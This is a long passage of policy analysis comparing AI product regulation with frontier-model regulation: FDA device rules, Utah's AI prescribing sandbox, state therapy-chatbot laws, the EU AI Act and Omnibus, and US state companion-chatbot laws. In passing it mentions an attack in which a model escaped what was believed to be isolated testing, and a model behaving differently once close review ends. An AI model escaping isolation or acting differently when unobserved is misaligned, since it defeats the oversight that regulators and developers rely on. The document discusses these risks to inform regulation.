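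By the autumn the paper had drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the companies that make these tools to be responsible for their safety, since those companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This is persuasive when the choice is between a doctor and a device company, but the device company could make the same argument about the model's developer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has members on both sides of that second argument, and its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on feedback from both device manufacturers and foundation model providers.

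### State laws on AI therapy

States license doctors and therapists, so they can regulate AI that does a clinician's work even if the FDA does not treat it as a device. In 2025 Illinois, Nevada and Utah each passed a law on AI in mental health.

Illinois bans companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but not to make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide professional mental health care, or to offer a system specifically programmed to do so. Neither law covers most general chatbots, for reasons similar to an intended-use test. The Illinois law exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy, and Nevada's ban on offering systems doesn't apply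 to a general assistant that isn't "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care.

Utah allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions. According to National Law Review, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user's first session, again after a gap of seven days, and whenever the user asks. Its supplier may not sell users' health information. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* describes an unusual incentive in the law, which gives suppliers a defense against enforcement if they have kept proper documentation and written a detailed policy on safeguards. The policy must cover how licensed professionals took part in development and how the company regularly tests the chatbot.

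Of the three states' laws, only Utah's gives a company a reason to make an AI therapist better, since the other two ban even an excellent one. The bans are easier to enforce, though, and a policy document does not prove that a chatbot is safe. The states also disagree with the federal government. Limbic offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent, and the FDA has admitted it to a pilot that exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data. The same service appears to be unlawful in Illinois unless a therapist conducts the sessions.

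### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah has gone further by allowing AI to renew prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that agrees to safeguards, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The company Doctronic began its AI renewals in January 2026, the first programme of its kind in the country according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

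Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew 192 listed medicines, none of them controlled substances, but cannot start a new treatment or alter an existing one. Doctronic sends the state monthly figures, including how often doctors agreed with the software, and reports any harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

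A second company, Legion Health, received approval in April to renew psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. In October, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI writes initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The pilot's physician review has three stages, much like Doctronic's (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

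| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves every case before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Weekly |
| Serious errors that could remain if full review found none | Up to about 1 in 400 | Up to about 1 in 170 |

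The last row uses a rule of thumb. If reviewers check *n* cases and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, assuming the reviewers miss nothing. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases, doctors checking all of Doctronic's first 1,250 patients would have about a 12% chance of seeing one.

Nolla's AI acts more independently than Doctronic's and has fewer fully reviewed cases, but a poor choice of acne cream rarely does lasting harm, while Doctronic's drug list includes blood thinners such as apixaban. The difference in review is therefore reasonable on the FDA's two axes.

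A weakness of Doctronic's phases is that they advance by patient count. The protocol names measures such as agreement between doctors and the AI, but it sets no score the software must reach before doctors step back, and the count doesn't restart if the company changes the underlying model. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* is better on the first point. The office expects companies to publish the results that triggered each phase change, and to compare the AI's rate of disagreement with doctors to the rate at which doctors disagree with one another.

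The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state on 20 April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years without an assessment, and complained that nobody had consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must escalate complex cases to a physician and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. The agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician, which partly answers the first complaint. The lack of consultation is harder to excuse, since Doctronic's proposal presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that in designs like these, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is deliberate, because the pilot would save doctors little time if they had to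 check every case indefinitely.

Utah can suspend only its own rules, so federal law still applies under the agreement. The FDA had authorised no generative device by September, so Doctronic's pilot has evidently run without the agency's approval. On 5 October the state announced partnerships with third-party evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* (2026). Testing a prescribing system may teach evaluators skills closer to frontier evaluation than those New York's bias auditors gained, because they have to work out how an open-ended model fails.

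### What frontier rules could borrow

Incident reporting is probably the easiest tool to carry over to general-purpose models. A device manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The Hugging Face break-in showed that SB 53 has no comparable rule for loss of control over a model. A frontier law that also covered near misses could have required OpenAI to report the attack without a dispute over definitions. Legislators would need their own list of reportable failures, such as agents escaping isolation, because it is hard to estimate how likely a repeat would be to kill someone.

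Change plans would also be useful to a frontier regulator. Unlike the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves under SB 53, a change plan needs the FDA's approval and must state in advance which test results are acceptable. A frontier regulator could require similar plans for updates to an existing model, such as further training or access to new tools. They would work less well for completely new models, because developers train those to get abilities the old ones lacked and so can't list the changes beforehand.

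Approval in stages needs more adaptation to work for frontier models. Utah's version works because a doctor can look at one prescription and usually tell whether it is wrong. Reviewing everything a new frontier model did for its first 500 users would show a lot about its accuracy but almost nothing about whether a later user could get help with a pathogen. Unlike acne software, the model might also behave differently once the close review ended. Stages for a frontier model would have to depend on who has access, moving from isolated testing to use inside the company, then selected outside testers, a public API and finally published weights. The developer would have to provide evidence before each step. A frontier regulator would also have to start earlier than device law, which mostly begins when a company wants to try its product on patients or sell it, because the Hugging Face attack began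 in what OpenAI believed was isolated testing.

The FDA has proposed accepting less certainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in practice, even though its guidance on other devices already allows it. The trade is sensible for acne, where a doctor can spot a bad pattern and the state can end the pilot, but it is much riskier for frontier models. Monitoring after release would catch some problems in these models, particularly since users keep finding new ways to get abilities out of them. But withdrawing a model would not undo the harm if it had already helped someone release a pathogen, and a model whose weights are public cannot be withdrawn.

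All of these tools assume a defined use. The FDA decides whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks for particular patients, and researchers can measure whether their acne cleared up. Nobody can weigh benefits against risks this way for a general-purpose model, because it has so many uses and, as with Leicht's tutor, the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. The FDA's comparison with doctors is somewhat useful, since a medical licence covers a wide range of work and an exam tests only a sample of it. But a licensed doctor remains the same person from month to month, so the comparison doesn't account for a developer replacing a model overnight.

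A regulator could avoid measuring benefits by setting a limit on risk alone, roughly as nuclear regulators do when they require adequate protection regardless of cost. But evaluators of frontier models have nothing comparable to the methods nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a reactor will fail. Cotra objected to frontier audits for this reason.

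## What happens in the EU when product law and model law apply together?

The FDA can refuse to authorise a symptom checker, but it doesn't supervise the company that trained the model inside it. The EU regulates both the product's maker and the model's developer under one statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act is the best available test of how product rules and model rules work together when the same legislators write them. But most of its product rules do not yet apply, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed many of them in July 2026.

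### The Act's two tracks

The product track covers AI systems, meaning finished software rather than the underlying model. It bans a few practices, requires that people be told when they are dealing with certain AI systems, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, choose suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and ensure that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure, and it must pass a conformity assessment before sale. The maker can sometimes do this assessment itself, but in other cases must hire a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has approved to check products.

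An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, so it covers the résumé screener. Annex I lists the EU's existing product safety laws in two sections. AI in a Section A product, such as a toy, lift or medical device, must meet the requirements of both the Act and the product's own law. Very little of the Act applies directly to Section B products, such as cars and aircraft. The EU instead adds similar requirements to each product's own law. The companion app is usually on neither list, so its maker mainly has to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

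The model track covers general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added the chapter on models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. Developers of models with systemic risk must document them, report incidents, ensure cybersecurity, test the models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and reduce the risks they find.

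### Who enforces each track

Only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn from the market, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that evaluators can access source code, and ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

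National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office takes over when the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model inside it. The Omnibus extended this rule to corporate groups and gave the AI Office authority over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. But it left Annex I products with national authorities, even if the model's developer sells them.

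| Product | Made by an independent company | Made by the model's own developer |
|---|---|---|
| Toy bear | National authority | National authority |
| Symptom checker | National authority | National authority |
| Résumé screener | National authority | AI Office for the developer, national authority for the employers who use it |
| Companion app | National authority | AI Office |
| The model inside any of them | AI Office | AI Office |

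If a national authority suspects a developer's own companion app of breaking the Act, it can't open a case itself, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office has four months to say whether it will act. It can then enter the developer's premises, order explanations of how the system works and charge daily penalties if the company stalls.

Model regulators can also help product regulators. Under Article 75 of the Act, if a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. California has no such procedure for linking what it learns about chatbots to what it learns about frontier models.

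The AI Office may also use what it learns from inspecting a developer's chatbot for any purpose under the Act, which should include supervising the model. This is an advantage of having both tracks in one statute, because the EU's rule for using evidence gathered under a different statute is much stricter. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after X's Grok tool produced manipulated sexual images. The Omnibus allows officials to use information gathered under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

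### The toy bear

The European Union's new Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), covers products for play by children under 14. It sets detailed limits on chemicals, noise and flammability, but deliberately sets none for AI. According to its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, toys with AI must comply with the AI Act, so toy law should not set particular requirements for AI hazards. The testing company Bureau Veritas says the regulation will apply to toys placed on the market from 1 August 2030. Until then, toymakers follow a 2009 directive.

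Toy law keeps a general safety requirement for hazards it does not list. The manufacturer's safety assessment should also consider whether a connected toy could harm children's mental health, but only "where appropriate", a qualification that the European Parliament's *Toy safety* repeats.

The bear's treatment therefore depends on whether the AI Act classes it as high-risk. For that, the AI must be a safety component of the toy (or the product itself), and toy law must require a third-party conformity assessment.

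A teddy bear's chat function could count as a safety component even though it isn't there to protect anybody. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only for user assistance or convenience, but AI still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. A toymaker could argue that the bear's chat is entertainment, and a regulator could respond that Kumma told testers where to find knives and how to light a match. The regulator has the better argument where the toy is for three-year-olds. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, but the high-risk duties for toys don't begin until August 2028.

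The other test is about who checks the toy. A toymaker may assess its own toy if it has followed harmonised standards, which are technical standards recognised by the EU, for every requirement. Otherwise a notified body must assess it. Under the Toy Safety Regulation, choosing self-assessment doesn't take a toy out of the high-risk class. The AI Act adds a condition, which the Omnibus kept. The maker of a high-risk toy may assess it alone only if it has also followed standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for the Act, on quality management, which is not one of those requirements. If the duties applied today, every high-risk toy would need a notified body.

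If the bear is not high-risk, its maker has much less to do. The AI Act would still require the maker to disclose that the bear is AI, and forbid it to exploit children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. A national authority could probably still order a bear like Kumma off the market under the general safety requirement. But no official would have looked at the bear before it went on sale, and no law would set a specific standard for how it should talk to a child. The legislators who wrote the toy rules left AI hazards to the AI Act because they assumed it would cover them. People who complain about the overlap between the two laws tend to miss this possible gap.

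Where both laws apply, some of the paperwork can be combined. Each toy will need a digital product passport, an online record that officials and buyers can reach through a code on the toy or its packaging. Under the legal text in EdLaw's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport*, the passport can also serve as the AI Act's declaration of conformity if it contains the required information.

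### The symptom checker

There is no such gap for the symptom checker. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose, and the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how that regulation fits with the AI Act. Two groups of national representatives, one for devices and one for AI, endorsed this non-binding guidance in June 2025. Under the guidance, an AI device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, as it does for Class IIa and above. Most AI devices are in those classes, and software that tells patients how urgently to see a doctor almost certainly would be.

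Both laws then apply in full. The guidance's reason is that device law doesn't explicitly address the risks specific to AI. Many of the duties sound alike, and the last column of the table shows whether the maker can combine them, according to the guidance.

| Duty | Under device law | What the AI Act adds | Can the maker combine them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Safety and performance over the device's whole life | Risks to fundamental rights and from biased data | Yes, in one process |
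| Quality management | Written procedures for the company | Procedures for data, record-keeping and human oversight | Yes, in one system |
| Technical documentation | Design, software and clinical evidence | Design choices, training, testing and computing resources | Yes, in one file |
| Data | Clinical data that represent the patients | Quality criteria for training, validation and test data | Partly, since the criteria cover different data |
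| Assessment before sale | Notified body | The same notified body also checks the AI requirements | Yes, in one procedure |
| Monitoring after sale | Collect data and report harm | Watch for interactions with other AI systems | Yes, in one plan |
| Changes to the product | New assessment for a significant change | New assessment for a "substantial modification" | Unclear, because the two tests differ |

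The single assessment before sale avoids the most expensive duplication. Medical device law sets the procedure, and the AI requirements become part of it. Some symptom checkers might also count as emergency triage, a use listed in Annex III, but the Omnibus confirms that the device procedure takes precedence there too.

Changes to a device are harder to handle, because the guidance calls substantial modification an "autonomous concept" of the AI Act and leaves its relationship to device law for later guidelines. Makers can agree a plan for changes in advance, much like the FDA's change control plans, but the guidance describes this for systems that keep learning after sale. None of its 36 questions is about a device built on another company's general-purpose model. If the developer replaces the model behind its API, the maker of the symptom checker may have to work out under two laws whether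 its device is still the one the notified body approved.

The Omnibus also created an odd incentive to launch products early and leave them unchanged. The guidance had counted each device separately, so any unit sold after the start date would have had to meet the high-risk duties. The Omnibus counts by type, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same design without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A symptom checker that launches in July 2028 and never changes its model could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, while a competitor that switches to a safer model might have to comply with all of them. Device law would still apply to both.

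### What the developer must hand over

The maker of a high-risk symptom checker has duties that it can't meet alone. Article 10 of the AI Act, for example, sets quality criteria for training data, but the maker has never seen the data used to train the model it rents.

Article 53 helps the symptom checker's maker to some extent. A developer must give companies that want to build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties. The minimum includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and input formats, and the type and origin of its training data, but developers may protect their trade secrets. The information is also the same for every customer, so the maker would learn roughly what the model was trained on but nothing about how often it misses a heart attack.

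Article 25 goes further, but only for high-risk products. The product maker and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs "to fully comply". The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the list of things a supplier might provide, and made non-compliance punishable by fines. Under a separate paragraph, if a company turns someone else's finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk one, the original company must hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the new maker access for testing.

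Article 25 puts more direct pressure on model developers than most product rules do. It gives toymakers and device companies a legal reason to ask developers difficult questions, which in effect makes them additional inspectors. But developers can avoid this relationship. A chatbot company owes no help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, and a sentence in the terms of use is enough. The paragraph on model suppliers contains no such exemption, but a developer can still refuse to sell to medical companies. Small device makers will probably accept whatever contract a large developer offers, though the threat of fines gives them some bargaining power.

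The EU AI Act treats open-weight models inconsistently. Under Article 53, most developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to document it for product makers, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25 also has an open-source exemption, but that exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25 requires the developer to have a written agreement with every company that downloads its weights to build a high-risk product, including companies it has never heard of. A licence might count as the agreement, but it wouldn't cover the questions a device maker needs the developer to answer.

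It is also unclear who would fine a developer that withheld information. Article 25 is one of the product rules, which national authorities mostly enforce, while the Commission has exclusive authority over models. If a German authority fined an American developer for telling a device company too little about its model, the developer could argue that only the Commission had the power to do so.

### The dispute over sector law

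The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Negotiators disagreed much more about which law should govern the products than about the delay.

Parliament wanted sector law to prevail. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March. A paper by the Council of the EU (2026) from 17 April lists Parliament's proposal to delete Section A and move its contents to Section B among five political issues still to settle. The move would have taken toys, lifts, medical devices and the other Section A products out of the Act's direct reach. Supporters' case was that companies would have one rulebook and one regulator who knows the product. The symptom checker's two tests for a changed product are a fair example of what they wanted to avoid.

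The case against moving product laws out of Section A is in the recitals of the final law. According to them, the AI Act addresses risks such as bias, unpredictable model behaviour and attacks by third parties, and so complements product law without duplicating it. Parliament got only machinery moved, and the other eleven laws in Section A stayed there. The Council had to agree to the final text, so national governments presumably refused to move the others.

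Parliament also secured a way to create further exemptions. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as a requirement of the Act, and it may then limit that requirement for the products concerned. The role of sector law will therefore still be argued product by product, in technical acts that few people outside the industries will read.

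The AI duties for machinery should formally survive the move, because the Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation, with a consistent level of protection, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, notes that the regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, but that its essential health and safety requirements still apply.

Moving a product to sector law simplifies compliance for the manufacturer, but it may also weaken the manufacturer's right to help from the model's developer. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the machinery rules must reflect, and Article 25 is not on the list. A company that builds a factory robot on a general-purpose model would still receive the standard documentation under Article 53, but it would have no right under the Act to a written agreement on access and help. If Parliament had succeeded with medical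 devices, the symptom checker's maker could have lost the same right.

One change in the Omnibus goes in the opposite direction. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and any system that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces such material. The recitals list cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse as possible safeguards. A rule about systems therefore gives a developer that sells its own image generator a legal reason to change the model itself.

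In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the reform more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels merely bought time. She believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and would have preferred deeper cuts. The European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes much the same result as a success because the simplification kept the law's main provisions. Raposo is right that postponing a duty doesn't make it clearer. But the fines under Article 25 and the AI Office's wider authority are substantial changes, and neither reduces the burden on developers.

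### Standards and notified bodies

Late standards contributed to the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. Without standards, companies don't know in detail what will satisfy the law, and notified bodies don't know what to test.

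Notified bodies were late too. The Omnibus attributes part of the delay to the slow creation of national authorities and of the framework for conformity assessment, but it doesn't give the number of bodies that are ready. It tries to speed up the process by letting organisations apply once for approval under both the AI Act and a product law. Bodies that already assess devices or toys may also check the AI requirements if their existing approval covered certain points, such as independence and expertise.

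That shortcut may expire before most makers need it. A recital describes it as a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end about six months before the high-risk duties for products begin. But the article itself sets only a deadline of 28 January 2028 for the bodies to apply for full approval under the AI Act.

The Omnibus does more for audit capacity through an annex of codes, which a body applying for approval must use to state which products and which kinds of AI it can assess. Generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, has its own code, and agentic AI falls under another for emerging technologies. A laboratory that tests toys for sharp edges would also need the generative code before it could assess a talking bear that uses generative AI. New York never tested the competence of its bias auditors, so the European design is clearly better on this point.

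By 2028 or so, European governments should therefore have a list of organisations approved to test products built on general-purpose models. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and people from those organisations would be plausible candidates. But the codes certify skill in checking a product against requirements, whereas a systemic-risk evaluation tests what a determined attacker could do with a model. Some skills will carry over, such as designing tests for software that answers differently each time.

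### Enforcing the model chapter

Developers have even fewer official standards than product makers. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked anybody to write standards for general-purpose models. It relies on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare. A developer can use the code to show how it complies, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following a harmonised standard would. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give the code general legal force.

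The model chapter has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office got its enforcement powers in August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office said it preferred to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which might intensify after 2 August. The Office would use its formal powers if a dialogue didn't resolve its concerns.

Starting with dialogue is sensible while nobody has settled how to measure systemic risk, but a private conversation produces no decision that the public can read or that other developers can use as precedent. If the AI Office told one developer that its incident reporting was too narrow, a competitor with the same practice might never hear of it, and neither might the maker of the symptom checker. For AI systems under its own authority, by contrast, the AI Office must publish any decision in which it finds a violation or makes a company's promises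 binding.

### Avoided or moved?

Because the AI Act contains both product rules and model rules, most of the conflict between them now arises within the Act. People still argue about whether a toy's conversational function is a safety component, whether sector law should replace the Act, and which authority may question a developer about a customer's product. The single assessment and single technical file did avoid some conflict, but they address the overlap between product law and the Act's own product rules, and could have existed without a chapter on models.

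Product rules and model rules are connected mostly by Article 25, which gets information from developers to product makers, and Article 75, which gets it from the AI Office to national authorities. Legislators could have put the same provisions in two separate statutes, but the strict rule on sharing information between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act suggests that they would then have made the exchange harder. Article 25 begins to apply only with the high-risk duties, so its value is still untested. If device makers report in 2029 that developers answer their questions and fix the faults that device makers find, the EU will have shown that product rules can help govern models.

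There is little evidence so far that product rules hinder model rules in the EU. The product duties were delayed by 12 to 16 months while the model chapter kept its dates, and legislators left the developers' duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged even though they had the whole Act open for amendment. The remaining danger is that the AI Office will have too few staff. The Omnibus gave it a larger share of chatbots and other products to supervise, and responsibility for some of their assessments before sale, alongside its work on frontier models. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to provide adequate staff and money, but subject to the ordinary budget. If the money falls short, the same specialists will have to handle daily complaints about popular chatbots and test models for systemic risk.

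## How much do separate product rules fragment a company's obligations?

The EU keeps most of its product rules and model rules in one statute. In the United States, a company's obligations depend on where its users live, and people who call this a patchwork usually start by counting bills. In *AI Regulation in 2026*, Niparko (2026) gives one of the highest counts, with 1,539 AI bills introduced in the states in 2026 and 280 enacted. He credits the figures to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which tracks bills for state lawmakers.

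State interest in regulating companies has grown. The NCSL counted 86 bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). But these totals are a poor guide to any one company's duties, because most bills fail and most of the laws that pass don't apply to it.

### How many laws bind a company?

*2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by the bill-tracking firm MultiState, counts 136 AI laws for 2025. Of these, 65 were about deepfakes, 19 covered only government use, and 26 did things like set up a study group. The other 26, or 19%, put duties on private companies that build or use AI. One of them, SB 53, covers frontier models. The rest cover subjects as varied as companion chatbots, rent-setting software, nursing titles and customer service at food delivery companies.

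No company has to obey all 26 rules. An ordinary companion app would fall under about six, including SB 243, New York's companion law and a Texas ban on using AI to encourage self-harm. It would fall under a few more if it presented itself as a therapist or nurse.

Other researchers count fewer binding laws. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, in 12 states, regulated developers or deployers. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The State of State AI* (2025), considered only measures likely to affect private companies and found 20 that had passed in 2025. The researchers clearly use different criteria, since MultiState's 26 laws for 2025 alone come from 13 states, one more than Hayden found over three years.

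If Hayden's and MultiState's proportions held in 2026, between 34 and 53 of the 280 new laws bind private companies. Even this range may be too high, because the NCSL seems to count generously. Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, found only 109 new AI laws by 1 July, when most legislatures had finished for the year (*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026).

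Binding rules have multiplied fastest for chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who compiled the tracker, listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states before California added Adam's Law (SB 1119) in September. These counts make it harder to argue that the patchwork is exaggerated.

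### One companion app, four states

The companion app is one of the four products built on the same model. Its maker rents the model through an API and sells subscriptions to adults and teenagers in every state. The table compares four of the laws the maker must obey, as they will stand in July 2027, to see whether one design could satisfy them all. Most of the detail comes from Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). The New York column covers the state's 2025 law but not the chatbot provisions in its latest budget.

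| | California | New York | Oregon | Washington | One design for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Designed to simulate a sustained human relationship | The same, through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Human-like and able to sustain a relationship | The app is covered everywhere |
| Age test | Determine every user's age, or protect everyone as a child | None | Operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | Operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | California's |
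| Disclosure that it is AI | If a reasonable person could think it human | At least every three hours | If a reasonable person would think it human; every three hours to minors, with a break reminder | At the start and every three hours; every hour to minors | Washington's intervals with Oregon's break reminder |
| Crisis protocol | Referral; if a threat is imminent, notify a linked parent or give quick access to a crisis line | Detect and refer | Evidence-based detection, referral, further help if the user continues | Detection that includes eating disorders; no content describing how to self-harm | All of these together |
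| Reporting | Yearly, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | None | Yearly, on a public website | Protocol and number of referrals, on the operator's own site and app | One count, published and also sent to California |
| Enforcer | Injured users | Attorney General | Injured users | Injured users or the Attorney General, under consumer protection law | No design helps here |

One strict design satisfies almost everything in the first five rows, and the remaining states add little. Connecticut, Georgia and Hawaii also call for hourly notices for minors. Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado require tools for parents, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (2026), but Adam's Law already requires operators to build default settings that only a parent can change. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* suggests that companies operating nationally consider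 adopting the most restrictive rules.

Checking users' ages is the expensive part of compliance. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an app will mostly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system, which places the user in one of four age brackets. Users who arrive through a web browser send no such signal, and for them California's proposed regulations would accept facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic checks, but would not let the operator simply ask their age. Colorado also requires age estimation, and its draft regulations suggest that it will accept largely the same techniques.

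Gluck expects that some operators may show Washington's hourly notices to all users, because it is difficult to tell minors from adults. Adam's Law makes this less likely, because a company that has to determine users' ages for California can use the result in Washington too and show adults a notice every three hours.

Instead of adopting the strict design, an operator can comply at lower cost by identifying minors and keeping them out. Adam's Law then requires only the age check and a published description of it, and most of the duties towards minors in Oregon and Washington no longer apply. The operator must still meet SB 243's requirements in California for an AI disclosure, a suicide protocol and a yearly report, because those cover adults too. A small company that finds the combined rules for children too much trouble will probably exclude minors, which is the result Newsom feared when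 he vetoed AB 1064.

### Where the laws really conflict

Two laws conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. No laws in the table conflict in this way. A notice given every hour also satisfies a rule that requires one every three hours, and a protocol that covers eating disorders also covers suicide.

The Illinois and Oregon rules come closest to conflicting. Illinois bans AI therapy without a licensed professional, while Oregon requires further help, based on clinical best practice, for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. A maker that used one script everywhere might break the Illinois law if the script talked a user in Chicago through a crisis as a clinician would. Handing the user over to a human counsellor would solve the problem, but it costs more than a script.

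Differing definitions cause more trouble than differing duties, except for the companion app, which every state means to cover. Suppose another company sells a homework tutor that remembers its pupils and chats with them. Oregon exempts educational software. Washington exempts it only if the tool is narrowly tailored to the curriculum and offers no open-ended companionship. California has no general exemption for tutors sold directly to families, and its definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of. The company needs a lawyer's opinion for each state before it knows whether it has any duties. The same is true of general assistants such as ChatGPT, so developers of frontier models face this uncertainty too.

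Using one design across states also can't reduce the number of people entitled to sue. If the app's crisis detection failed for a month, injured users in Oregon could claim at least $1,000 per violation, as in California. In Washington, a court could triple the damages, up to $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. New York's Attorney General could open a separate case. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes these private lawsuits as a trend, since earlier AI laws mostly left enforcement to attorneys general.

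Different start dates also add some work. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and most of Adam's Law follows six months later. A company that builds only for the January deadline will have to do part of the work twice.

### Who pays

All four laws bind the operator, which in the example is the product maker. The product maker pays for the age checks, the crisis detection, the lawyers and the records, while the developer of the rented model has no duties under these laws and at most answers the product maker's questions. The companion app has no deployer, but deployers bear much of the cost of other product rules. MultiState classifies 16 of its 26 laws as imposing duties on organisations that use AI in their business, such as health insurers and utilities.

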